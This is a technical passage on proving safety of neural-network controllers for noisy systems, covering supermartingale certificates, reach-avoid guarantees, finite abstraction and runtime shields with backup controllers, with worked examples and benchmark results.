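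For the second condition, the learner keeps a list of training states. For each state $x$ it samples 16 possible next states $x'_1, \dots, x'_{16}$ and computes the penalty

$$\max\Big\{ \tfrac{1}{16}\textstyle\sum_i V(x'_i) - V(x) + \varepsilon_{\text{train}},\; 0 \Big\} ,$$

which is zero if $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ on average over the sample. Another penalty applies when $V$ is too low at states sampled from outside the safe set. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the penalties, which means that the controller learns to behave in a way that makes the certificate true. Ansaripour and colleagues got steadier results when they froze the controller for the first three rounds and trained only the certificate.

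The verifier has to account for the states between those on the list, because a penalty of zero on the listed states proves nothing about the others. It also has to account for the difference between the average of 16 samples and the true expected value.

It handles the states in between with a grid. Every state $x$ lies within a distance $\tau$, the mesh, of some grid point $\tilde x$. Let $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ be the Lipschitz constants of the controller and of the system's dynamics. At $x$ and $\tilde x$ the controller's actions differ by at most $L_\pi \tau$, so under the same noise the next states differ by at most $L_f(1 + L_\pi)\tau$, and the values of $V$ there by at most $L$ times that. The present values of $V$ differ by at most $L\tau$. It is therefore enough to check, at every grid point where $V$ could be $M$ or more in the surrounding cell, that

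$$E[V(\text{next state from } \tilde x)] < V(\tilde x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L\,\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big) .$$

If all three constants were 2, $K$ would be 14, and with a mesh of 0.0007 the expected value would have to fall by more than 0.0098 at each of these grid points. Networks with steep slopes need a very fine grid, so training also penalizes large Lipschitz constants.

The expected value has no closed formula because $V$ is a neural network, and more samples would give only a statistical estimate. The verifier uses a method from Lechner and colleagues to bound it. It divides the range of the noise into small cells. For each cell, it finds an upper bound on $V$ at the next state by *interval arithmetic*, which passes a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. The sum of these bounds, weighted by the probabilities of their cells, is an upper bound on the expected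 value. If the noise is unbounded, the verifier first replaces each noise variable with its cumulative probability, which lies between 0 and 1. This requires the noise variables to be independent.

To check the third condition, the verifier uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound on $V$ in every grid cell that touches the outside of the safe set, and compares each bound with $M + L\Delta$.

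When the second condition fails at some grid points, the verifier adds them to the training list, and the learner trains again. The loop ends when no counterexample remains and the third condition also holds. If the loop reaches a time limit first, the program returns no controller. The method can also check an existing controller, in which case it trains only the certificate.

### Two benchmarks

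Ansaripour and colleagues ran the loop on the pendulum and on a simpler system with two state variables, linear dynamics and a limit on the control. The simpler system's variables range from −0.7 to 0.7, and the dangerous states are two rectangles in opposite corners. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. On the simpler system, the loop used a mesh of 0.0007 and succeeded after 5 rounds and 3,660 seconds. On the pendulum, it used a mesh of 0.003 and took 4 rounds and 2,619 seconds.

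The dangerous states make up about 3% of the state space in the simpler system and just under 2% for the pendulum. The safe sets still test the method, because some controllers can let the system leave either one, but their size leaves a lot of room for the core and the buffer.

For the pendulum, the learner's training penalty used the verifier's margin $\tau K$ instead of the fixed $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$. With the fixed margin, the learner needed 8 rounds and 7,004 seconds. The value of $p$ was 0.97 with either margin. On the simpler system, however, using $\tau K$ was slower, taking 7 rounds and 4,405 seconds, and $p$ was 0.78 in that run.

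The computation needed for the check grows linearly with the size of the networks but exponentially with the number of state variables. At the meshes above, each benchmark needs roughly 2,000 grid points per variable, or four million in all. A system with six state variables would need about $6 \times 10^{19}$ at the same resolution, and better hardware won't help much with growth this fast. Ansaripour and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using uneven grids to reduce it.

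### A walk on 0 to 10

We can test the theorem behind these results by hand on a random walk over the whole numbers from 0 to 10. At each step, the walk goes up by 1 with probability 0.25 and down by 1 with probability 0.75, but stays put if the move would take it below 0 or above 10. The safe set is {0, 1, 2}.

Let $V(x) = x$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 1$. The Lipschitz constant is 1, and so is the largest step. All three conditions hold:

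- $V$ is never negative.
- From any position between 1 and 9, the expected change is $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$. From 10 it is $-0.75$.
- Outside the safe set $V$ is at least 3, which is equal to $M + L\Delta + \delta$.

With probability 1, the walk leaves the safe set {0, 1, 2} infinitely often, although the theorem implies that it should eventually stay there for good. The walk returns to 0 infinitely often, and each visit gives it a 1 in 64 chance of going straight up to 3, independently of earlier visits. In the long run each position is a third as likely as the one below it, so the walk is outside the safe set about 3.7% of the time. It leaves about once every 54 steps and stays out for two steps on average.

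The same problem occurs when the state isn't restricted to whole numbers. Suppose the state can be any real number from 0 to 10, and each step adds or subtracts 1 with the same probabilities, stopping at the ends of the range. If every number below 3 counts as safe, the same $V$ and constants satisfy the conditions, and the walk still reaches 4 infinitely often. The state space is closed and bounded and the dynamics are continuous, as the method assumes.

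The problem is with the bound $p$. In the appendix with the full proof, Ansaripour and colleagues use the maximal inequality to show that, each time the system steps out of the core, it has probability at most $p$ of leaving the safe set before re-entering the core. They then treat $p$ as a limit on the probability of ever leaving the safe set. But a system that returns to the core can step out again, and each new excursion is another chance to leave the safe set.

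In the walk, an excursion from the core {0, 1} starts with a step to 2. From there the walk leaves the safe set by stepping to 3 with probability 0.25, and otherwise returns to 1. The bound $p = 2/3$ is correct for a single excursion. But the chance that ten excursions all stay inside the safe set is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, and it tends to zero as the number of excursions grows. The probability of ever leaving is therefore 1, not $2/3$. Repeated crossings also invalidate Clark's barrier theorem, although in that case they all happen in an instant.

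Henzinger and colleagues still cite the method in 2025 as one that covers stability.

### What the conditions do prove

The first half of the argument is sound. From any state, the system reaches the core with probability 1, in at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ steps on average. From position 10 in the walk, this bound is 20 steps and the true average is 17. After every later exit from the core, the expected time to return is at most $(M + L\Delta)/\varepsilon$, however long the system has been running. The symmetric random walk of the first section lacks this stronger form of recurrence.

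The conditions also limit how often the system is away from the core. $V$ rises by at most $L\Delta$ on a step from a state where it is below $M$, and falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average on a step from any other state. Over a long period, the average fall per step can't exceed the average rise, because $V$ can't go below zero. The long-run share of time with $V \ge M$ is therefore at most $L\Delta/(L\Delta + \varepsilon)$. For the walk, this bound is two thirds, while the true share is one third.

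Neither persistence nor the bound on the total number of steps outside the safe set follows. For the walk started at 0, that bound would be 12 steps over all time, but the walk spends about 37 of every thousand steps outside. Ansaripour and colleagues also use the same formula to plot expected stabilisation times for their two benchmarks. The part of the formula that gives the time to reach the core, $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$, remains valid.

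The benchmark systems may still settle. If we change the walk so that it can't go up from 2, the same $V$ and constants still satisfy all three conditions, but the walk never leaves the safe set once inside. Since the conditions hold both for a system that settles and for one that doesn't, we need something more to determine whether a system settles.

In the benchmarks, the noise may be small enough to make persistence possible. In the simpler system, each step's noise is at most 0.002 in one variable and 0.001 in the other, while the control can move the second variable by 0.1. If the system starts at the centre, setting the control to $-3x_1 - 4x_2$ keeps both variables within 0.15 of the centre forever, whatever the noise. The dangerous corners begin at 0.6 in the first variable and 0.4 in the second, so persistence is possible in this system. The trained networks may well achieve it,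 but the certificate doesn't prove that they do.

### What a proof of permanence needs

The 2016 certificate for persistence by Chakarov and colleagues also requires that $V$ not rise on average anywhere inside the safe set. Outside it, $V$ must still fall by at least $\varepsilon$ on average at each step. If $V$ is also never negative, its total expected decrease is at most $V(x_0)$, so the expected number of steps spent outside, over all time, is at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$. With probability 1, the number of steps outside is therefore finite and the system eventually stops leaving the safe set.

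Ansaripour and colleagues explain why they didn't use this certificate. Because of the margin $\tau K$, their verifier always checks a slightly stricter condition than the one being proved. To prove that $V$ doesn't rise inside the safe set, it would have to show that $V$ falls there, and hence everywhere. That is impossible because a continuous function on a closed and bounded state space has a minimum, where it can't fall any further. They therefore place no condition on $V$ in the core, which makes the certificate learnable but removes the condition that permanence depends on.

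Any persistence proof that uses a continuous $V$ satisfying the 2016 conditions on a closed and bounded state space also proves invariance for some smaller region inside the safe set. This region consists of the states where $V$ is lowest. None of them can be outside the safe set, because $V$ would then have to fall below its minimum. Inside the safe set, the average next value can't exceed the minimum, and no single value can be below it, so the next value equals the minimum with probability 1. The system therefore never leaves the region.

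This is why permanence is much harder to prove than return. For return, it is enough that steps taken outside the safe set move the system toward it on average. Permanence also requires some part of the safe set from which no possible noise can push the system out. When the noise is normally distributed and affects every state, no bounded region of this kind exists, as the previous section showed, so no controller can achieve permanence.

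When the noise is bounded, as in both benchmarks, a separate check could supply the missing step. The check would look for a level $m$ such that every state with $V \le m$ is safe and no possible noise takes $V$ above $m$ from any of these states. The verifier already computes an upper limit on $V$ for each cell of the noise, so it could compare the largest of these limits with $m$ instead of adding them up. Because the limits are cautious, the check could reject a controller that does settle.

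When the state space is unbounded, permanence can also arise in another way. If we remove the floor from the walk on 0 to 10, so that it can keep falling for ever, it leaves {2, 1, 0, −1, …} only finitely often. For this case, Henzinger and colleagues use a certificate function that starts at a negative value $\eta$, falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average while it is not above zero, and changes at each step by an amount within an interval of width $w$. The probability that it ever reaches zero is at most $e^{8\varepsilon\eta/w^2}$. For the walk without a floor, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $w$ is 2, so the probability of reaching the edge from 10 steps below it is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The true probability is $3^{-10}$, about 1 in 59,000.

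### Certificates since 2024

More recent work puts return and permanence into a single condition, which makes the difference between them easy to see. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, use a *Streett pair*, which consists of two sets of states $A$ and $B$. A trajectory satisfies the pair if it visits $A$ only finitely often or visits $B$ infinitely often. Their certificate is a nonnegative function $V$ that

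- falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average in states that are in $A$ but not in $B$,
- may rise by up to a fixed amount on average in $B$,
- and does not rise on average anywhere else.

If such a function exists, the system satisfies the pair with probability 1. For recurrence, $A$ is the whole state space and $B$ is the safe set, so $V$ may rise whenever the system is safe. For persistence, $A$ is everything outside the safe set and $B$ is empty, so $V$ may never rise. In these terms, the three conditions of Ansaripour and colleagues form a recurrence certificate in which $B$ is the part of the core where $V < M$.

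The same paper by Abate and colleagues gives a full proof of settling for one example. The system is $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t$, as in the previous section, but the noise is now spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and the system starts at 100. It has to settle between −1 and 1 without first falling below −1. The certificate is $V = x + 1$ until the state first drops below 1, and 0 from then on. While $x$ is at least 1, $V$ falls by at least 0.5 on average at each step, which proves that the state eventually drops below 1. The rest of the proof uses a *supporting invariant*, a set that the system provably never leaves. Here the set is the states between −0.2 and 1, because the next state from any of them is between −0.2 and 0.6. This part of the proof doesn't use $V$ or averages.

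Abate and colleagues also find the controller automatically. They leave the factor 0.5 unknown, choose a simple form for $V$ and the invariant, such as piecewise linear functions, and give the resulting inequalities to a solver. This avoids the grid and the training, but it only works when the expected next value of $V$ has an explicit formula. There is generally no such formula for a pendulum whose dynamics include a sine and whose controller is a neural network.

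Henzinger and colleagues arrive at the same requirement through automata, which are simple machines that read a trajectory and accept or reject it. Their automaton for persistence starts in a waiting state. At any moment when the system is safe, the automaton may switch to a second state, which requires the system to stay safe from then on. If the system later leaves the safe set, the automaton rejects the trajectory. A proof of persistence therefore has to specify when to switch and show that the system never leaves the safe set afterwards. In the walk on 0 to 10, no time to switch works, because the chance of staying in {0, 1, 2} forever is zero from every position. An automaton for recurrence doesn't need such a switch, because it only has to record each visit to the safe set.

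Many systems return with high probability but not with probability 1, because a few trajectories end in a state from which return is impossible. Henzinger and colleagues handle these systems by combining two certificates. The certificate with the exponential bound above shows that the system avoids such states with probability at least $p$. The recurrence certificate of Chakarov and colleagues shows that a system that avoids them visits its target infinitely often. Together they prove recurrence with probability at least $p$. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) uses the same approach for Streett pairs, where the guaranteed probability is 1 minus the average starting value of the safety function.

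Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, study how many recurrent systems these certificates can cover. The certificate of Abate and colleagues can't cover some of them, even among programs without randomness. One example is a program that counts down from 1, then from 2, then from 3 and so on forever. It always returns to the start of its outer loop, but each trip takes longer than the last. A Streett certificate can't prove this because $V$ may rise by only a fixed amount at each return, which isn't enough for trips that keep getting longer.

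Without the fixed limit on the rise, the certificate covers exactly those systems whose expected number of steps in $A$ before the next visit to $B$ is finite from every state. It still does not cover the symmetric random walk, whose expected return time is infinite. To cover such systems, Kura and Unno assign a probability distribution to each state instead of a number. In theory this works for every Streett condition that holds with probability 1, but these certificates are hard to find automatically. Their tool instead uses lists of numbers compared in dictionary order, and it has proved properties that the Streett certificate cannot.

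For a controller, the more restrictive certificate is often more useful. The counting program would pass a test for recurrence, but the share of its time spent away from the start of the outer loop grows toward 1. A fixed limit on the rise rules this out, for the same reason that it limited the time away from the core. The pendulum meets such a limit automatically, because $V$ can't change by more than $L\Delta$ in a step.

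## Reaching a target without touching an unsafe region

The certificates in the previous section prove that a system returns to its safe set and bound how long this takes, but they don't restrict where it goes in the meantime. A car that skids off the road, crosses a busy pavement and rejoins the road still satisfies a ranking supermartingale's guarantee, because it has returned to its safe set. For the recovery itself to be safe, the car has to reach the road before it reaches any failure state, which is the reach-avoid property.

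*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) describes the first method for proving reach-avoid guarantees over unlimited time for noisy systems with general nonlinear dynamics. The method produces a neural controller and a neural certificate together.

### A climb from 1 to 1/(1−p)

The designer specifies a target set, a set of failure states, a set of starting states and a probability $p$ below 1. A *reach-avoid supermartingale* is a continuous function $V$ of the state that satisfies four conditions.

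1. $V(x) \ge 0$ in every state.
2. $V(x) \le 1$ in every starting state.
3. $V(x) \ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ in every failure state.
4. There is an $\varepsilon > 0$ such that the expected value of $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ in the next step from every state outside the target where $V(x) \le \frac{1}{1-p}$.

The first and last conditions are nearly those of a ranking supermartingale. The other two mean that $V$ must grow tenfold before the system can fail if $p$ is 0.9, and a hundredfold if $p$ is 0.99. Such growth is unlikely because $V$ tends to fall.

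To prove the guarantee, we follow $V$ along a trajectory until the system reaches the target or $V$ reaches $\lambda = 1/(1-p)$. From then on, we hold the value at 0 in the first case and at $\lambda$ in the second. Neither change raises the value, so the process is still a nonnegative supermartingale starting at 1 or less. By the maximal inequality, the probability that it ever reaches $\lambda$ is at most $1/\lambda = 1-p$. By the earlier bound on return times, it also stops within $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average. Therefore, with probability at least $p$, the system reaches the target without touching a failure state, because $V$ stays below $\lambda$ on the way.

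The proof doesn't cover $p = 1$ unless there are no failure states, since $\lambda$ would be infinite. It also counts every trajectory on which $V$ reaches $\lambda$ as a failure, even if the system later recovers, so the true probability of success can be much higher than $p$.

The process stops at the target, so the proof uses the maximal inequality only once. It therefore avoids the mistake in the previous section's stabilisation proof, which applied a bound for one excursion to all of them. The guarantee also ends at the target, so if the system later leaves, the new excursion carries its own risk of entering the unsafe region.

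### A robot near a staircase

The same argument works from any state. A system at $x$ fails before reaching the target with probability at most $V(x)$ divided by the lowest value of $V$ on the failure states. If $V$ is 3 at a dangerous state and at least 1,000 on the unsafe region, one recovery fails with probability at most $3/1{,}000$, or 0.3%. (Dividing $V$ by 3 puts this in the form above, with $p = 0.997$.)

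For example, suppose a delivery robot has slipped one tile off its lane, and a staircase begins four tiles off. At each step the robot moves one tile closer to the lane with probability 0.9 and slips one tile further away with probability 0.1. Let $V(x) = 3 \cdot 7^{x-1}$, where $x$ is the number of tiles from the lane. This is 3, 21 and 147 on the three tiles in between and 1,029 at the staircase. The expected next value is

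$$0.1 \cdot 7V(x) + 0.9 \cdot \tfrac17 V(x) \approx 0.83\,V(x),$$

so $V$ falls by at least 0.51 on average at every step, and all the conditions hold. The robot therefore falls down the stairs in at most 0.3% of its excursions. The exact figure for this walk is 1 in 820, or 0.12%.

The distance $x$ is a simpler certificate of return. It decreases by 0.8 per step on average, so the robot needs at most 1.25 steps on average to return. But $x$ is 1 at the start and 4 at the staircase, so it only guarantees that the chance of a fall is at most 25%. To guarantee a much smaller chance, a reach-avoid certificate has to rise very steeply towards the failure states.

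For recovery, the starting states must include every state where an excursion can begin. If a passer-by could knock the robot two tiles off its lane, that excursion would begin at $V = 21$, and the bound would be 21/1,029, or 2.0%.

The guarantee also requires the designer to know the dynamics and the noise. If the floor is wet and the robot slips with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, it reaches the stairs in 1.2% of its excursions, four times the certified limit. The certificate stops being valid once the slipping probability reaches 0.125, and the robot's software would not reveal this unless someone measured how often the robot slips.

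### Three control tasks

Žikelić and colleagues find $V$ with the learner-verifier loop of the previous section. They tested it on three tasks, each with two state variables and bounded noise. The first is a linear system with a limit on the control. The second is the pendulum, which starts with its angle within 0.3 of upright and its velocity within 0.3 of zero, and has to bring both within 0.2. In the third, an agent travels from the left or right edge of a square to its centre without hitting an obstacle above or below the centre.

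They compared the method with a ranking supermartingale trained without regard to failure states. They rescaled this function to be at most 1 at the starting states and used its lowest value on the failure states to compute a probability. In a separate test, they gave the loop a controller trained for only 20 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 100, and let the loop retrain it.

| Task | Rescaled ranking supermartingale | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Undertrained controller, after retraining |
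|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | failed |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% | 80.9% |

Searching only for a certificate, with the undertrained controllers frozen, failed on all three tasks. The reward in the initial training already favoured reaching the target and penalised the unsafe region, so a suitable reward alone did not produce a controller that the method could certify. The linear system ended with a higher probability after a worse start, which suggests that these percentages depend on how the search went as well as on how safe the systems are.

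Each run had a limit of three hours. Badings, Koops and colleagues later reimplemented the method and timed it on one graphics card in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024). For the linear system, certifying a probability of 80% took 88 seconds on average, and certifying 99.9% took about 12 minutes. For the pendulum, certifying 80% took 12 minutes, and certifying 90% did not succeed within the 30-minute limit.

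Probabilities of this size are too low for a system that has to recover often. With a guarantee of 92.1% per excursion, the guaranteed probability of surviving every excursion falls below one half by the ninth.

### Chaining controllers

A system may be too far from its target for one controller to bring it back with a useful guarantee. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) split the task into stages. Their method, CLAPS, represents the task as a graph in which each node is a region of states and each edge is a reach-avoid task from one region to the next. The graph has no loops but can contain alternative routes.

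CLAPS works through the nodes in order. For each edge leading into a node, it trains a separate controller and certificate, searching for the highest probability it can certify. It then keeps the best route to the node. It skips any edge whose starting node already falls short of the probability required for the whole task. When the system runs, it follows one controller until it enters the next region, then switches to the next one.

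If the first controller reaches its region with probability at least $p_1$, and the second stage succeeds from there with probability at least $p_2$, then both stages succeed with probability at least $p_1 p_2$. The second bound holds however the system arrived, because the second certificate covers every state in the region and the noise in later steps is independent of what came before.

In the test, an agent subject to random noise had to cross a square building with nine rooms, from the bottom left room to the top right, without touching a wall. The loop could not certify any controller for the whole journey. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a controller that occasionally hit a wall. CLAPS, with up to four hours per edge, certified nine edges with probabilities from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best complete route went up one room (72.3%), across two rooms (61.5%) and up again (74.5%),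 which gives 33.0% overall. CLAPS couldn't certify a seemingly simpler route through the bottom right room.

The combined controller never touched a wall in the plotted simulations, so its real success rate is probably far above the 33% that the proof guarantees. To guarantee 99% over three stages, each stage would need a guarantee of about 99.7%, and over ten stages each would need 99.9%.

This is why Žikelić and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for a single edge. Suppose the expected next value of $V$ is at most $\gamma V$, for some $\gamma$ below 1, outside the target and up to the level $\lambda$. They prove that every reach-avoid supermartingale has such a $\gamma$. Then $V(x_t)/\gamma^t$ is also a supermartingale until the process stops. As before, $V$ can change by at most $L\Delta$ per step, so it needs at least $N = (\lambda - 1)/(L\Delta)$ steps, rounded down, to climb from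 1 to $\lambda$. By then the rescaled quantity has reached at least $\lambda/\gamma^N$, so the chance of failure is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}.$$

In their example, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L\Delta = 0.5$. With $\lambda = 100$, this gives $N = 198$ and lowers the bound on the probability of failure from 1% to 0.14%. They conclude that the improvement grows exponentially with $\lambda$.

The theorem is correct, but no certificate can have the numbers in the example. $V$ is continuous, so it equals 100 somewhere between the starting states and the walls. There it would have to fall by 1 on average, but a single step can change it by at most 0.5. With these values of $L\Delta$ and $\lambda$, $\gamma$ has to be at least 0.995, and the bound on the probability of failure is 0.37% at best. By the same reasoning, the improvement is at most a factor of about 2.7 when $N$ is large, whatever $\lambda$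 is.

### One failure in a million

Verifying a high probability takes a lot of computation. For $p = 0.999999$, the level $\lambda$ is a million, so $V$ has to rise from 1 to a million over the distance between the starting states and the failure states. This makes its Lipschitz constant very large, and the verifier's safety margin $\tau K$ grows in proportion, so the grid has to be extremely fine.

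Badings and colleagues train a network $W$ to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead. $W$ must be at most 0 at the starting states and at least $\ln \lambda$ on the failure states, which is 13.8 when $\lambda$ is a million. The condition on the expected value becomes

$$\ln E\big[e^{W(x_{t+1})} \mid x_t = x\big] \le W(x) - \varepsilon .$$

The function $e^W$ is then an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the earlier proof applies. Working with $W$ makes it easier to check the states between grid points. An error of $\tau K$ in $W$ multiplies $e^W$ by $e^{\tau K}$, so the error in $e^W$ is small wherever $e^W$ is small. The older check had to allow for the steepest slope everywhere. In an example with $p = 0.9999$, the new check permits a grid more than 60 times coarser in each direction, which means at least 3,600 times fewer points for two state variables.

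They also compute tighter limits on the networks' Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies the largest effects each layer can have, even when the neuron responsible has little influence on the output. Weighting neurons by their influence lowers the limit from 10 to 6 in a small example network, and a further refinement lowers it to 4. The verifier also subdivides only those grid cells where a finer grid could make the check succeed.

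The table gives the highest probability certified for each system, the average time on one graphics card, and the number of successful runs out of ten.

| System | State variables | Certified probability | Time | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 s | 10 |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 s | 9 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s | 10 |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s | 10 |
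| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 s | 10 |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 s | 9 |
| Four-variable system | 4 | 99.99% | up to 90 min | 5 |

If each recovery succeeds with 99.9999% probability, a system could go through 10,000 excursions with a total risk of about 1%. Under the pendulum's earlier guarantee of 92.1%, the risk over just ten excursions could be as high as about 56%.

The method still needs tuning. Badings and colleagues started from twelve pendulum controllers, trained with four standard algorithms for three lengths of time each. One choice of training settings failed for five of the controllers. Another worked for all twelve but failed on some controllers for other tasks.

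These results are from 2024, and later methods may have gone further. The number of state variables is still the main obstacle. A drone needs twelve for its position, orientation and rates of motion, so four is far too few for most practical systems. Work from 2026 covers a wider range of problems. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains neural certificates for systems in continuous time, where a certificate that rises from 1 to $\beta$ guarantees success with probability at least $1 - 1/\beta$. It also notes that when training and certification are separate, a failed check gives engineers little guidance on how to improve the controller. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* lets the certificate change over time, and notes that an earlier method for fixed periods gives overly cautious bounds and works only for systems with few variables.

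### Dividing the state space into boxes

Verification by *finite abstraction* replaces the continuous system with a finite model and computes the probability of failure in that model, so it doesn't need a certificate function. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) does this for neural controllers that choose from a finite list of actions. The randomness in the systems it studies comes from faulty hardware, which carries out an action twice with probability 0.2.

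MOSAIC divides the starting states into boxes, then splits each box until the network gives the same action throughout each piece or the pieces reach a minimum size. For each piece and each possible fault, interval arithmetic gives a new box that contains every state the system could reach in one step. Repeating this for a fixed number of steps produces a *Markov decision process*, a finite model in which each state has several options and each option leads to the next state at random. Here the options are the pieces of a box. The solver always picks the piece most likely to lead to failure, so the result is an upper bound on the true probability of failure. If the bound for a starting box is too high, MOSAIC splits that box and repeats the analysis.

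Bacci and Parker analysed a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, each over seven time steps. The pendulum's model had about 225,000 states after 50 rounds of splitting, and its analysis took about 50 minutes on a desktop computer. The cart's model had up to 75,000 states, and its analysis took about 30 minutes. The method only builds boxes that the system can reach from its starting states within the seven steps, so it avoids laying a grid over the cart's whole four-dimensional state space. It also gives a separate bound for each group of starting states, which shows where the controller is safe, whereas a reach-avoid certificate usually gives one probability for the whole starting set.

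The main drawback is that the guarantee covers only a short period. Each new box includes some states the system can't reach, and these errors build up with every step. Žikelić and colleagues point out that the finite model therefore has to grow with the length of the period. A certificate avoids this because its one-step check covers unlimited time.

MOSAIC also bounds only the chance of failure, so it doesn't show that the system returns. For short excursions, a similar calculation could cover both failure and return. After seven steps, the robot near the staircase is still between its lane and the stairs in only 0.06% of its excursions, so a seven-step analysis would account for almost all of its recoveries.

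## A backup controller that takes over from a learned one

Each certificate in the last two sections applies to one particular neural network. If further training changes the network, the new version must be verified from scratch, and the computation grows so fast with the number of state variables that even four are difficult. Engineers can leave the network unverified if they add a much simpler *backup controller* and prove only that it can return the system to safety from wherever the network is about to take it. A runtime check, the *shield*, tests each action the network proposes and switches control to the backup if the action fails.

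*Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) describes a forerunner, the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a verified linear one that can do the same task less well. The verified controller works only inside a region that is usually very small, which also restricts the high-performance controller. In later designs, the backup only has to keep the system safe, not do the task, so it can work from many more states.

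### Room to brake

Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a wall, and its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 40 metres to stop. A neural network proposes to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second. That would carry the car about 2 metres forward and raise its speed to 20.3 metres per second, and the backup would then need about 41.2 metres to stop it. The shield therefore allows the acceleration if the wall is at least 43.3 metres away. If the wall is nearer, the backup brakes, and it has enough room because the shield checked for this at the previous step.

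This argument holds regardless of how the network works. It requires a prediction of the braking distance and a set of states in which the backup can keep the car safe forever. Here, those are the states in which the car is stationary.

Goodall carries the argument over to noisy systems. One test system is a cart that must keep a pole upright. A run fails if the pole tilts by more than 0.21 radians (12 degrees) or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of its track. The backup is a linear controller, which pushes the cart with a force proportional to how far the state is from upright and at rest. That point lies inside an *invariant set*, a region that the system never leaves while the backup is in charge, whatever the noise. This region serves as the safe set. States outside it but within the limits are dangerous, and states beyond the limits are failure states.

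A state is *recoverable* with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, when the network acts for one step and the backup then acts for up to $N$ steps, there is a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ that the system both stays within its limits throughout and reaches the invariant set within those steps. At step $t$, the network acts if the present state is recoverable with the tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ set for that step, and the backup acts otherwise.

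### Predicting the way back

To apply this rule, the shield has to predict how a recovery would go. Goodall learns the dynamics with *Gaussian processes* instead of assuming a formula for them. A Gaussian process fits a function to data and gives a mean and a variance for each prediction, with a larger variance where data are scarce. Each state variable has its own Gaussian process, which by default learns from 1,000 recorded steps.

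1. Start from the measured state, with the known variance of the sensor noise.
2. Predict the mean and covariance of the next state, then of the one after it, and so on for up to $N$ steps. The default is 20.
3. After the first step, the input to each prediction is itself uncertain, and the exact distribution of the result has no formula. Replace it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. Because the backup is linear, both have explicit formulas.
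4. Around each predicted mean, draw an ellipsoid that extends $z$ standard deviations in every direction, where $\Phi(z) = 1 - \varepsilon_t$. For a tolerance of 0.0001, $z$ is 3.72.
5. Let the network act if all the ellipsoids lie within the limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

The alternative is to simulate many recoveries and see whether any fails. With a tolerance of 0.0001 and 99% confidence, each decision takes about 46,000 recoveries, all of which must succeed. Goodall tried only up to 5,000. For the cart and a 20-step recovery, choosing an action took 36 seconds with 5,000 simulated recoveries and 1.7 seconds with the formulas. A smaller tolerance requires no extra computation with the formulas, since it only changes $z$.

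The network trains on 16-step runs simulated with the learned model, starting from recorded states. It can therefore make mistakes in simulation, and it acts in the real system only through the shield.

### From one recovery to a whole run

The proof shows by induction that, at every step, the backup can return the system to the invariant set with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon_t$. The claim holds at the start because the system begins in the invariant set. At each later step, if the check passes, the network acts, and passing the check guarantees the claim. If the check fails, the backup continues the recovery that an earlier check approved.

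To turn this into a bound for a whole run, suppose the system breaks its limits at some point, and consider the last step at which the network acted. The backup has been in charge since then, so the system has followed the very path that the check at that step examined, and the noise was one of the unlucky outcomes that have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon_t$. Every failure can be assigned in this way to a step at which the check passed. By the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities,

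$$P(\text{the system breaks its limits within } T \text{ steps}) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T} \varepsilon_t .$$

Only steps where the network acts use up this allowance. If the backup acts at every step, the system never leaves the invariant set.

The claim in the induction does not hold at every moment. The delivery robot of the previous section falls down the stairs in 0.12% of its excursions. If it slips a second tile away from its lane, the chance that it falls before getting back rises to 1.2%, and the shield can only leave the backup in charge. The union bound still holds, because one robot in ten slips like this and the other nine get back to their lane, so the average chance of a fall is still 0.12%.

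The theorem guarantees epsilon-safety but not recurrence. It shows that the system could return to the invariant set at any time, but the network may keep it outside for the whole run as long as the checks keep passing.

### What a tolerance of 0.0001 buys

With a tolerance of 0.0001 at every step, a run of 200 steps is guaranteed to stay within its limits with probability at least 0.98, and a run of 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.90. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second takes 4.3 million steps a day, so it would need a tolerance of about two in a billion to guarantee a 99% probability of staying within its limits for one day.

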